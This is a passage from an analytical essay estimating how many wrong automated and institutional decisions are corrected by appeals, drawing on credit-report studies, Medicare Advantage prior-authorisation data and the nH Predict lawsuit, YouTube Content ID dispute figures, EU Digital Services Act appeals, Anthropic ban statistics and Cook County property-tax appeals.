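Only 3.9% of the people invited took part in the study, though the FTC compared participants with non-participants and expected any bias to be modest. The study also could not estimate how many errors worked in people's favour, because participants mostly disputed entries that hurt them.

The most comparable figure for unaided disputes comes from a 1992 study commissioned by the credit agencies' trade association and summarised by the FTC. Among people who had been refused credit, 8% asked for a copy of their report and 2% disputed something in it. People who have just been refused credit have more reason to look for mistakes than people who answer a researcher's invitation, yet they disputed about a thirteenth as often. The comparison is crude because the studies are twenty years apart and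 Congress gave Americans the right to free annual reports in between.

The 1992 study also shows how easily a low complaint rate can be mistaken for a low error rate. It found that 0.24% of refused applicants disputed something and then had the refusal reversed, which implied that only 0.24% had been refused because of an error. That inference holds only if everyone with a serious error finds and disputes it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, questioned that assumption in 2003.

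Most errors that go undisputed seem to do so because people never see their credit reports. In 1992 about a quarter of the people who obtained their reports disputed something, and the trade association's figures from 2003 imply the same share, which is close to the 26% in the FTC's guided sessions. The similarity could be partly a selection effect, since people who send for their report after a refusal may already suspect a mistake. But even in 2011, according to F&I Magazine, fewer than one in five Americans with a credit file obtained a copy in a year.

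Some people who find a mistake do not dispute it. In an industry-funded study from 2011, participants checked their own reports using a guidebook. They identified possible errors in 19.2% of the reports but disputed only 12.7%, even though the organisers sent reminders and offered incentives.

Disputes can also come late. *Disputes on Consumer Credit Reports* (Sandler, 2021) followed accounts opened between 2012 and 2019 in a large sample of credit records. The share that ever carried a marker showing a dispute ranged from 0.5% for store cards to 2.1% for general credit cards. These percentages are not comparable with the FTC's 26%, because they count accounts rather than people and miss disputes that lenders settled quickly. On average, the disputed accounts had been on file for more than two years before the marker appeared, and lenders may have been using a wrong entry throughout that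 time.

### From patients and borrowers to automated decisions

Appeals against AI decisions should catch a larger share of errors than malpractice claims do. An online appeal may take a few minutes and needs no lawyer, so nobody has to convince one that the case is worth taking. This would largely remove the barrier that Studdert and colleagues blame for keeping older and poorer patients from making claims, although a confusing website could become a new one. The malpractice figures of 1.5% and 2.5% are therefore poor forecasts of how many wrong automated decisions people will challenge.

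There is less reason to expect that people will notice the error. An injured patient is in pain or spends longer in hospital, and so has some reason to ask why. Even so, Localio and colleagues suggest that many patients may fail to recognise negligent care, perhaps because they were already ill. If software never shows a job applicant to a recruiter and the applicant hears nothing, she has no decision to ask about. If she does get a rejection, she knows she has lost the job, but she can't tell from the rejection whether it was a mistake.

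Telling people about a decision may lead more of them to dispute errors. American lenders must notify applicants when a credit report contributed to a refusal, and Sandler found that disputes are more common among people with low credit scores, who are refused more often. Sandler suggests that these notices may prompt people to check their files, though people with low scores may also have more errors to find.

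The FTC's results are also hard to apply to AI. Guided review worked because participants knew the facts better than the credit agency did. Someone can look at a list of debts and recognise one that isn't hers. But the FTC's researchers checked only the data going into the scoring formula, not the formula itself, so their help would have been little use to Mary Louis, who objected to how the score treated her debts.

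Finding the catch rate of an automated system would require repeating the medical design on its decisions. Part of the work would be much easier than it was in New York, because a company that handles its own appeals can link them to decisions by case number instead of matching misspelled names. The company would also need a random sample of decisions and reviewers who do not know which ones people appealed. Audits of platform decisions partly meet these needs. The reviewers would also need a standard that covers the model as well as the data, or they would approve the same mistakes.

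The sample would have to be large. Suppose reviewers examined 10,000 adverse decisions and found 100 of them wrong, of which appeals had already corrected four. The catch rate would be 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 10%. That estimate would be too imprecise to detect a small improvement from a redesigned appeal form, but it would be enough to rule out that appeals were catching most of the errors.

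## Health insurance appeals and what a reversal rate can show

Health insurers' appeal records cover millions of decisions, far more than the hospital or credit studies, but they do not show which of those decisions were wrong. The fullest records come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that now insure more than half of Americans on Medicare. Almost all members are in a plan that requires prior authorisation for some services, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. Insurers report their decisions and appeals each year to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare.

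Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorization requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million of them in full or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded in whole or in part. About a quarter of the denials were partial. For example, an insurer might have approved 10 of 14 therapy sessions, and an appeal that won two more would count as a success.

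The appeal rate varied by insurer, from 1.6% at Kaiser, which mostly operates its own hospitals, to 19.9% at CVS. Kaiser also had the lowest reversal rate, 51.0%, and Centene had the highest, 95.5%.

### Newer figures and other kinds of insurance

Reversal rates look lower for 2025. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports 67% for Medicare Advantage, 47% for Medicaid plans run by private insurers, and 43% for plans people buy for themselves on the federal Affordable Care Act (ACA) Marketplace.

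KFF calculated the 81% and 67% figures for Medicare Advantage differently, so the drop does not show that insurers became less willing to change their decisions. The 2024 figure comes from counts that all insurers sent to CMS. For 2025, KFF collected percentages from the websites of the six largest insurers, which cover 69% of members. It could use only standard requests because most insurers did not publish appeal results for urgent ones. Few insurers gave the number of appeals behind their percentages, so KFF weighted the percentages by membership.

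That weighting can change the result considerably. Suppose two insurers have equal numbers of members, and one reverses 900 of 1,000 appeals while the other reverses 40 of 100. Together they reversed 85% of appeals, but the average of their reversal rates, weighted by membership, is 65%. Kaiser, whose members appealed least in 2024, reversed only 40% of appeals in 2025, so it would pull the weighted average down.

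The missing counts also make it impossible to calculate an appeal rate for 2025 from these data. For the Marketplace, KFF's earlier *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* (2025) found that people appealed fewer than 1% of denied in-network claims, and that insurers upheld 56% of the denials they reconsidered. Those claims were mostly for care that patients had already received, so the rates are not directly comparable with those for prior authorisation either. After treatment, a patient may let the doctor's office sort out the bill, and the office may correct a code and resubmit the claim without appealing.

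Surveys suggest that many people do not know they can appeal. The Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, surveyed working-age Americans for *Unforeseen Health Care Bills and Coverage Denials by Health Insurers in the U.S.* (2024). Fewer than half of those with a billing error or a coverage denial had challenged it, most commonly because they were unsure they had the right. The share who did challenge was still far higher than the rate insurers report, but this survey, like those of everyday legal problems, missed problems that people had not noticed or had forgotten.

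### What is known about the software

None of these figures separates denials that involved AI from the rest. KFF notes that a bill before Congress would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approve or deny using AI. The survey cited by Monahan found that insurers' use of AI is widespread, but that does not establish how many denials AI causes or how many of those are wrong.

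The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient leaving hospital with similar past patients and estimates how much more care the patient will need. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Wendell Potter, a prominent critic of the insurance industry, UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died (*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, 2026). Lokken's estate and other patients or their families sued in November 2023.

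The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict instead of doctors to decide coverage, and required staff to follow it or be fired. They also allege that when patients won an appeal, UnitedHealth promptly issued another denial, and that it paid the few claims that neared the end of the appeals process to keep them out of court.

UnitedHealth denies this. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a tool for planning care. According to the memorandum, around 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve coverage but not deny it, and must refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 physicians. Even if so, the physicians might still rely heavily on the program's estimate. How much the estimate influences decisions is one of the main things the plaintiffs would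 have to prove.

No court has decided who is right. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim allowed two of the seven claims to go ahead. Both were based on the insurance contract, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. Federal Medicare law blocked the rest. None of the plaintiffs had completed the four levels of appeal that the law normally requires before a lawsuit. Tunheim excused them, partly because the alleged repeat denials would make appealing futile. At that stage a judge has to treat the allegations as true, so the ruling is not a finding that UnitedHealth did any of this.

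A year later the same court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, but did not decide whether the program makes coverage decisions. It also cited a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The investigation's finding is stronger evidence than the complaint because it does not come from a party to the case. However, naviHealth took over reviewing requests in the same month that the program came into use, so the increase could be due to the new reviewers, the software or both.

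The case has not yet gone to trial. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, UnitedHealth Group again denied any liability and pointed out that the court had not approved a class action. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for that approval and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may slip, because on 1 September the court extended one deadline and told the two sides to propose new dates for others (*Minute Entry*, 2026).

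The case has become known on social media for an AI with a "90% error rate". Potter explains that the plaintiffs based this figure on the share of appealed denials that were eventually reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. UnitedHealth replies that the plaintiffs' paragraph on reversals seems to draw partly on data for the whole Medicare Advantage market. Even if both numbers were correct, and 0.2% of denials led to appeals, successful appeals would account for only 0.18% of all denials. The true error rate could be anything from 0.18% to more than 99%.

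### From two rates to a range

The same arithmetic works for the 2024 figures. An appeal rate of 11.5% on 4.1 million denials means about 470,000 appeals. Insurers reversed about 380,000 of those denials, or 9% of all denials, and about 3.6 million denials went unappealed. Suppose for now that every reversal corrected an error and that every upheld denial was right. Then:

Catch rate = ar / (ar + (1 − a)u)

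Here a is the appeal rate, r is the reversal rate, and u is the share of unappealed denials that were wrong. Insurers report a and r but not u.

| Unappealed denials that were wrong | Errors left standing | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 2% | 73,000 | 84% |
| 10% | 363,000 | 51% |
| 30% | 1.1 million | 26% |
| 80.7%, the same as appealed denials | 2.9 million | 11.5% |
| 100% | 3.6 million | 9.5% |

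If unappealed denials were wrong as often as appealed ones, the share of errors that appeals caught was the same as the share of denials that were appealed, whatever the reversal rate was. Appeals caught at least half of the errors only if no more than about one in ten unappealed denials was wrong.

Fewer than 1% of denied Marketplace claims are appealed, and 44% of those appeals succeed, so reversals make up less than half a percent of denials. If even 5% of the unappealed denials were wrong, appeals caught at most about 8% of the errors.

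### Why appealed denials are not typical

Whether u is likely to be anywhere near 80% depends on which denials people appeal. The classic analysis of this problem comes from lawsuits. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that the cases that go to trial are a poor guide to the ones that do not. If both sides can see who would win, they can save money by settling. In the simplest version of the model, they go to trial only when the plaintiff is sufficiently more optimistic than the defendant:

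Pₚ − P_d > (C − S) / J

Pₚ and P_d are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff will win. C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, S is their combined cost of a settlement, and J is the amount at stake. Disagreements this large mostly arise in close cases. So if both sides have the same amount at stake and make only small errors in judging their chances, plaintiffs should win about half of the trials, however many claims were sound. If a new law made most claims valid, defendants would settle more of them, and the cases that went to trial would again be the close ones.

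Insurance appeals do not fit the prediction of a 50 percent success rate. Patients do not usually bargain with the insurer over a denial, an appeal costs much less than a trial, and the insurer decides the first appeal. Most people who drop out do so without reaching a settlement. Still, the success rate among disputed cases cannot simply be assumed to hold for undisputed ones.

The selection effect could run in either direction. Doctors may appeal only their strongest cases, which would make the remaining denials less likely to be wrong. Or people may give up because they are ill or do not know that they can appeal, so that many strong cases are never appealed. Figures for particular services give some indication of the direction. The Medicare Advantage figures come from the health department's Office of Inspector General, as summarised in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization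 Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). The figures for traditional Medicare, which requires prior authorisation for only a few services, are from 2022.

| Service | Appeal rate | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage: nursing facilities | 18% | 95% |
| Medicare Advantage: rehabilitation hospitals | 31% | 43% |
| Medicare Advantage: long-term hospitals | 36% | 36% |
| Traditional Medicare: medical equipment | 1.5% | 63.9% |
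| Traditional Medicare: outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% |
| Traditional Medicare: ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% |

In each programme, the service with the lowest appeal rate had the highest reversal rate. One would expect this if people with stronger cases are more likely to appeal. But the services differ in many other ways, including how clear their rules are. The pattern also does not hold across insurers, since Kaiser had both the fewest appeals per denial and the lowest reversal rate.

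In Medicare Advantage, the appeal rate rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, yet KFF found that insurers reversed more than eight in ten appealed denials every year. If only 30% of the additional appeals had succeeded, the overall reversal rate would have fallen to about 63%. People seem to have appealed more denials without running out of good cases, although changes in the services covered or in how insurers handle appeals could have hidden a decline in the strength of the cases. This is some reason to think that if people appealed slightly more denials, those appeals would also often succeed. The trend is little evidence about the millions of denials that people are least likely to appeal, which include those that patients and doctors accept as correct.

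### Reversals without errors, and errors without reversals

The calculation above also assumed that appeals always reach the right answer. A reversal can instead mean that the first request lacked a document, which the doctor supplied on appeal. The insurer was then wrong about whether the patient needed the treatment, but may have been right given the information it had. The distinction hardly matters to a patient waiting for care, but anyone checking whether the software works needs to make it, because the remedy might be a better request form rather than a better model.

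Insurers may also reverse denials for strategic reasons. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and KFF points out that losing there would hurt the plan's quality rating. An insurer that expects few appeals might therefore prefer to reverse the denials that are appealed. That would help explain why 95% of appeals over nursing facilities succeed. Frequent wrongful denials would also help explain it, and the reversal rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

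Assuming that 10% of the unappealed denials were wrong, the catch rate would be 51% if all 380,000 reversals in 2024 corrected errors, but 34% if only half of them did.

An upheld denial can also be wrong. If Nick van Terheyden had given up when Cigna rejected his appeal, he would have appeared in the records as rightly refused. Wrongly upheld denials make little difference to the total in Medicare Advantage, because insurers upheld only about 91,000 denials on appeal. If half of those were wrong, the catch rate in the example would fall from 51% to 48%. Such errors matter more for Marketplace plans, which uphold most appealed denials and have no automatic outside review.

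Repeated denials would also distort the figures. If the allegation against UnitedHealth is true, a patient could win three appeals in a row, receive a fourth denial and give up. The records would show three appeals and a reversal rate of 100%, although the patient had lost the coverage.

### Checking the denials that nobody appealed

The most useful missing number is the share of unappealed denials that were wrong, and the only way to estimate it is to read a sample of them. The Inspector General came close to doing this in *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns About Beneficiary Access to Medically Necessary Care* (2022). Reviewers examined a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 of the largest insurers had issued during one week in June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed. They found that 13% of the denied requests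 met Medicare's coverage rules.

This makes the most pessimistic row of figures hard to believe. If unappealed denials had been wrong as often as insurers reversed appealed ones, the reviewers should have found errors in about 80% of the sample. The result also gives a rough catch rate. In 2019, 7.5% of denials were appealed and insurers reversed a little over 80% of those, so appeals overturned about 6% of all denials. If every reversal corrected an error of the kind the reviewers were looking for, appeals caught a little under half of those errors.

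That is probably too high. The reviewers judged requests by Medicare's rules and the records in the case file, so they would not have counted a denial as wrong if a necessary document arrived only on appeal. Some of the 6% must be reversals of such denials. In other cases the insurer had asked for more documents when the file already contained enough, so a doctor who sent more and won had corrected an error. With only 250 cases, the 13% could be off by about four percentage points in either direction.

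An insurer already has its appeal results, so it could estimate its own catch rate more precisely, and fairly cheaply, by sampling only the denials that nobody appealed. Suppose independent doctors read 400 of these and found 40 wrong. With the 2024 appeal figures, and still treating every reversal as a corrected error, the possible catch rate would narrow from 9–100% to roughly 45–60%.

To deal with the remaining assumption, insurers would have to record why they reversed each denial, whether the appeal included new documents, and whether software had recommended the denial. They would also need to link repeated requests and denials for the same patient. The reporting changes now under way cover little of this. CMS is testing the collection of figures for each type of service and expects to require them from 2027, and a rule it proposed in 2026 would make insurers publish the counts behind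 their percentages. Those data would show where people appeal and how often they win, but not how many unappealed denials were wrong.

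## Appeals against automated decisions by online platforms

An insurance appeal can take documents, a doctor's time and weeks of waiting. Online platforms have removed most of that work. Software checks what people upload, a notice appears on their screen, and the form for objecting is usually a few clicks away. Yet on YouTube, uploaders dispute only about one automated copyright claim in 200, which suggests that inconvenience is not the main reason people put up with wrong decisions.

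### From a match to a copyright strike

Content ID is YouTube's system for finding copyrighted material. Record labels, film studios and other approved rightsholders supply reference files, and software compares uploaded videos with them. A match usually becomes a claim on the video without human involvement. Depending on the rightsholder's settings, the claim blocks the video, diverts its advertising revenue or tracks its viewing figures.

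YouTube warns uploaders about matches during upload, so they can cut the matching passage before they publish. They can also accept the claim or dispute it. YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim* lists three valid reasons for a dispute: the uploader has the rights, a copyright exception such as fair use applies, or the match is a mistake. The dispute goes to the claimant, not YouTube, which says it cannot know who has licensed what.

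| Step the uploader takes | What the claimant must do to keep the claim or removal in force | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute | Reinstate the claim | 30 days |
| Appeal | File a legal request to remove the video | 7 days |
| Counter notification | Start a court action | 10 business days |

If the claimant misses a deadline, the uploader wins.

Each step requires more from the claimant than the last, but also carries more risk for the uploader. If YouTube accepts a removal request, it takes the video down and puts a copyright strike on the channel, and an uploader with repeated strikes can lose the channel. A claimant can file a removal request at any time, even in reply to the first dispute. Uploaders whose videos are blocked by a claim can skip the dispute and appeal directly, which is faster but means a strike could come sooner. YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim* also warns that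 people who repeatedly abuse the process can lose the right to appeal.

### Two and a half billion claims

YouTube's figures for 2025, reported in TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, cover 2,502,941,368 claims. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of those disputes. About 8.7 million disputes therefore succeeded, but that is only 0.35% of all claims.

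YouTube counts a dispute as successful, and so includes it in the 67%, if the claimant released the claim or did not answer within 30 days. It does not publish the two separately. The 67% is therefore not the share of disputed claims that were wrong, since a label facing thousands of disputes over small sums may let some valid claims lapse rather than spend time answering them.

A failed dispute doesn't mean that the claim was right either, because the claimant decides the dispute. In the second half of 2023, claimants rejected 1.4 million disputes, and uploaders appealed only 6% of those rejections. Uploaders filed 179,008 appeals in total, including those from people who had skipped the dispute step, and 54% succeeded. According to TorrentFreak, 75% of appeals against rejected disputes succeeded in 2025. Evidently, many claimants insisted on a claim when that took only a reply but dropped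 it when they had to make a legal request.

Disputes caught at least half of Content ID's wrong claims in 2025 only if no more than about one in 290 undisputed claims was wrong. This estimate uses the formula applied to the insurance figures and counts every successful dispute as a corrected error. Even if 99% of the undisputed claims were right, the other 1% would be 25 million wrong claims, and the catch rate would be about 26%.

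### When the video comes down

Rightsholders without access to Content ID can ask YouTube to remove a video by filling in a public web form. In 2025 uploaders filed counter notifications against 9.9% of these removals, about 267,000 in all. They challenged removals about 19 times as often as they disputed Content ID claims, although filing a counter notification is more demanding. It is a legal document and must include the uploader's address, which the rightsholder would need to sue.

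A removal takes down the whole video, whereas in more than 90% of Content ID claims in 2025, rightsholders left the video up and collected the advertising revenue. An uploader whose video is already gone also has less to lose by objecting. But removal requests may be wrong more often, because anyone can file one. In 2025, YouTube rejected more than 6% of web-form requests as probable false claims of ownership, and some false ones no doubt got through.

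Many of the challenges were weak too. In the second half of 2023, YouTube passed on only 21% of counter notifications to the rightsholder and rejected 76% because they lacked legally required details or did not explain the uploader's right to use the material. One common mistake is to write that the video credited the copyright owner, which does not amount to having permission. When the challenge rate is high, many of the challengers may therefore be mistaken about the law, and some may have a good case but explain it badly.

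Manual claims within Content ID also attract more disputes than automated ones, at 1.13% versus 0.54% in 2024, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. Both types of claim have the same dispute procedure, so its convenience cannot explain the difference.

Appeals can fail even when the person affected notices the error and knows who is responsible. In October 2026 the company Media Nov Records used an automated tool to claim Samantha Shokin's recording of "Bre Petrunko", a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song that nobody owns. Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026), which summarises reporting by 404 Media, reports that YouTube took down the video, gave her channel a strike and rejected both of her appeals. Shokin got the video back only after a 404 Media reporter emailed Media Nov, which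 dropped the claim within minutes. The company said the video "has not generated revenue or received views", though it had 125,000 views.

### Testing the system with uploads

Researchers can measure wrongful claims without relying on disputes by uploading videos whose copyright status they know. In *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert describe doing this with several thousand private videos. They report that Content ID had an over-enforcement rate of 45% (flagging videos it should have left alone) and an under-enforcement rate of 45% (missing videos it should have flagged).

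The experiment shows that wrongful claims can be common for some kinds of material, which a dispute rate of half a percent would not suggest. The 45% figure cannot be applied to YouTube's 2.5 billion claims, because the researchers chose what to upload and their mix of videos may differ from the public's. It is also the share of harmless test videos that attracted a claim, which is different from the share of claims that are wrong. For example, if 1,000 of 10,000 uploads infringe copyright, and software flags 550 of those and 1% of the other 9,000, then 90 of its 640 flags, or 14%, are wrong.

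Bechtold and colleagues call the technology advanced and blame the over-enforcement on "copyright trolls", who claim material that isn't theirs. The software may then match two recordings correctly, but the reference file should never have been in the system. Something like this happened to Murphy Campbell, a folk singer from North Carolina. Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026) reports that someone used a music distributor's access to Content ID to claim her videos of songs that had been in the public domain for over a century.

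A bad reference file causes systematic errors, and YouTube says one file can affect thousands of videos. In one case, a news channel supplied public-domain footage of a Mars rover as a reference, and Content ID then made claims against other channels that used the footage, including NASA's.

Even a few disputes could help correct an error that affects many videos. If a bad reference file leads to claims on 1,000 videos, and each uploader independently has a 0.51% chance of disputing, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. With 50 videos it is only 23%. Both figures would be higher if people dispute wrong claims more often than right ones, which they may well do. But the dispute goes to the claimant, who can release that one claim and leave the file in place. A YouTube team uses automated systems and manual review to look for bad reference files, and removing a file releases every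 claim that came from it. YouTube does not say whether disputes prompt the team to look at a file. If they do, one musician's dispute could lead to the release of claims on thousands of videos whose uploaders never objected.

### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users contest decisions about their posts and accounts. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' internal systems since the Act began to apply. Platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million.

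The rate was higher in more recent figures. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, totaled the reports of very large platforms for the second half of 2025 and found that they reversed their decisions, in whole or part, in 17.7 million of 45.3 million complaints, or 39.1%. Maynard points out that the platforms report these figures themselves and that TikTok, Meta and Google dominate the total. A change in which platforms receive complaints, or in what the complaints are about, could raise the combined rate even if no platform had become less accurate.

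Both percentages are reversal rates, so they don't measure how many people accepted a decision without complaint. They are still good evidence that easy review can provide remedies on a huge scale, since fifty million reversals would be unlikely if every user had needed a lawyer.

Users who lose an internal complaint can go to an independent dispute body. One of these, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, received more than 24,000 complaints between April 2025 and March 2026, Courthouse News reports. That is tiny compared with the 45.3 million internal complaints in half a year, though the Centre covers only some platforms. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes many default decisions, in which the platform did not send the disputed content and the Centre found for the user on procedural grounds. Such decisions, like lapsed Content ID claims, are weak evidence of who was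 right.

The Centre also hears complaints that a platform wrongly left content up, and it found many cases in which platforms should have removed hateful content. These complaints can reveal some errors that favour the person who posted it, the kind that a tenant or borrower would never report.

Even platforms do not always make their procedures easy to use. In November 2026 the Commission made commitments by Meta legally binding. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) says that people had needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach Meta's tool for reporting illegal content, and that Meta must now cut this to two. Meta also has four months to simplify challenges to its own moderation decisions. The click counts are for reporting other people's content rather than for appealing, but they are a reason to check how easy a procedure is before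 drawing conclusions from how few people use it.

### Banned accounts at an AI company

Losing an account is more serious than losing the advertising revenue from a video. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes how many accounts it bans and how many appeals it receives. The figures below come from Anthropic (2026) and its earlier editions, except those for late 2025, which come from the blog post *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*.

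| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturned per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6 |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned nearly eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months. The reversal rate tripled but the appeal rate barely changed, so anyone tracking only the appeal rate would have missed the increase in reversals. The new bans may have included more mistakes, or Anthropic may have become more willing to reverse its decisions.

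The 3.5% appeal rate is a share of banned accounts, not of people. A spammer with 500 accounts may open new ones instead of appealing 500 times, so honest users may appeal far more than 3.5% of their bans. Anthropic does not break down the bans by reason or publish how many were decided by software alone. The rates are also approximate, because an appeal can come in a later period than the ban.

### Why so few people object

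YouTube's first dispute figures, published in 2021, showed that uploaders had disputed fewer than 1% of claims and won 60% of those disputes. Keller (2021), in *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, concluded from these figures that "overblocking is real". A reply, Kluwer Copyright Blog's *YouTube's first copyright transparency report 2021* (2022), instead took the low dispute rate as a sign that few claims were unjustified, and pointed out that only experienced rightsholders get access to Content ID.

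Most undisputed claims are probably justified. Someone who adds a hit song to a holiday video, for example, usually knows that she doesn't own it. But treating every undisputed claim as justified repeats the mistake the credit industry made in 1992. There are so many claims that millions could be wrong even if most are justified.

Low stakes also explain much of why creators don't dispute claims. The guitarist Tomo Fujita says in Berklee's *Fair Play* that he never disputes them because it takes too long, so he gives up the advertising revenue. He uses his videos to attract students to his paid website. Adam Neely, another musician, does dispute claims, and Fujita says this is because Neely "spends so many hours on one video". Fujita's choice not to dispute is reasonable, and it doesn't depend on whether the claim was correct.

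Sometimes the stakes are high but a remedy would come too late. The creator of the animated series Lackadaisy, whose channel had a million subscribers, wrote in a social media thread quoted by Passionfruit that a video typically matters most in its first 24 to 48 hours, while a claim can take 30 days to expire. YouTube holds the advertising revenue during a dispute and pays it to whoever wins, but that does not make up for merchandise sales lost in the first two days.

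Fear of a strike is harder to measure. In the second half of 2023, 84% of failed appeals ended with the uploader cancelling the appeal or deleting the video, and 16% with a removal. YouTube gives some uploaders seven days to back down before a strike, so they may have done so because they feared one, or because they realised they had no case. Fear seems less likely to explain the 99.5% who never dispute, because a claimant can answer a first dispute by reinstating the claim, and YouTube says that removal requests at that stage are very rare. Uploaders may not know that, however. Fear of losing the account cannot explain why people don't appeal an Anthropic ban, because they have already lost it.

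Some creators complain in public instead. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein, 2024) examines videos in which YouTubers describe their experiences and challenge claims of infringement. Such a video can embarrass a claimant into backing down, as the reporter's email did for Shokin, but it does not count as a dispute.

Failure to notice the decision is the weakest explanation in the case of Content ID, because YouTube notifies uploaders of claims. But uploaders may not recognise that a claim is wrong. They may not know that a song is in the public domain, or whether their use of a clip counts as fair, and YouTube suggests that people who are unsure may want legal advice. Other platform decisions are easier to miss. If a platform shows someone's posts to fewer people without telling her, she may think her readers have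 lost interest.

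## Who appeals, and who does not

A catch rate is an average, so it can hide large differences between people. A company that corrects 10% of its wrong denials may correct 10% in every group of customers, or 18% for one half of its customers and 2% for the other. There were hints of such a difference in the malpractice studies, where the injured patients who made no claim were older and more often on public insurance than those who did.

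One group may be less likely than another to know that it can challenge a decision, to file a challenge, or to win once it has filed. A single figure, such as the share of denials that end up reversed, combines these gaps even though they need different remedies. A clearer notice, for example, does little for people who lose because reviewers treat them worse.

### Property taxes in Cook County

American property taxes allow an unusually close comparison. A local official estimates what each home would sell for. The owner pays tax in proportion to that estimate and can appeal if they think it is too high. In larger counties, software produces most of the estimates because officials cannot visit every home.

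*The Assessment Gap* (Avenancio-León and Howard, 2022) compared these estimates with sale prices across the United States. Black and Hispanic owners bore a 10–13% higher tax burden than white owners who received the same public services. Just over half of the gap arose between neighbourhoods, because the estimates took too little account of local conditions that affect sale prices. The rest arose between people living close to each other, and appeals are one possible cause.

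To test this, they linked appeal records from 2002 to 2015 in Cook County, which includes Chicago, to the race that owners had reported in mortgage applications. They compared owners in the same year and the same small census area, typically home to about 1,200 people.

| | County average | Black homeowners compared with white neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Owners who appeal in a year | 14.6% | 1.1 points lower |
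| Appeals that succeed | 67.4% | 2.2 points lower |
| Cut in the assessment after a success | 12.0% | 0.48 points smaller |

These small gaps multiply. At the county averages, appeals lower assessments by about 1.18% a year across all owners (14.6% × 67.4% × 12.0%). Subtracting the three gaps lowers this to about 1.01%, roughly a seventh less, and about half of the shortfall comes from filing. Avenancio-León and Howard estimated the yearly difference directly at 0.2 percentage points. They calculate that over the 14 years a typical owner keeps a home, this would add up to 2.8%, around half of the gap between neighbours. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure, since it assumes the yearly differences simply accumulate.

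Black owners had more reason to appeal, because their assessments were about 5% higher, relative to sale prices, than their neighbours'. Low income does not seem to explain this gap, which appeared nationally at every income level. Avenancio-León and Howard suggest that Black owners may be less confident that public institutions will serve them, but they could not test this because tax records contain no information about trust.

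They also cite an earlier study of the county by McMillen, who found that appeals made the tax more regressive, largely because so few came from the most overassessed homes. If so, the largest errors were among the least likely to be corrected.

### Knowing, filing and winning

Appeal records do not show whether people who never filed knew they could. Holz, Novgorodsky and Simon (2024), in *Racial Inequality in Property Tax Appeals*, surveyed 1,844 homeowners in Indianapolis and then followed them in the county's records. Before the survey, 64% of non-minority owners knew they could appeal, compared with 40% of minority owners, defined in the study as Black and Hispanic owners.

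Minority owners were motivated to appeal. In the control group, whose members were told only that they had the right to appeal, minority owners were 24 percentage points more likely than other owners to say they would like to. Yet 6.1% of them filed, compared with 7.3% of the others. We can't conclude much from that difference, because the control group contained only 82 minority owners and about five of them filed. In the year before the experiment, the gap in filing rates had been 45%.

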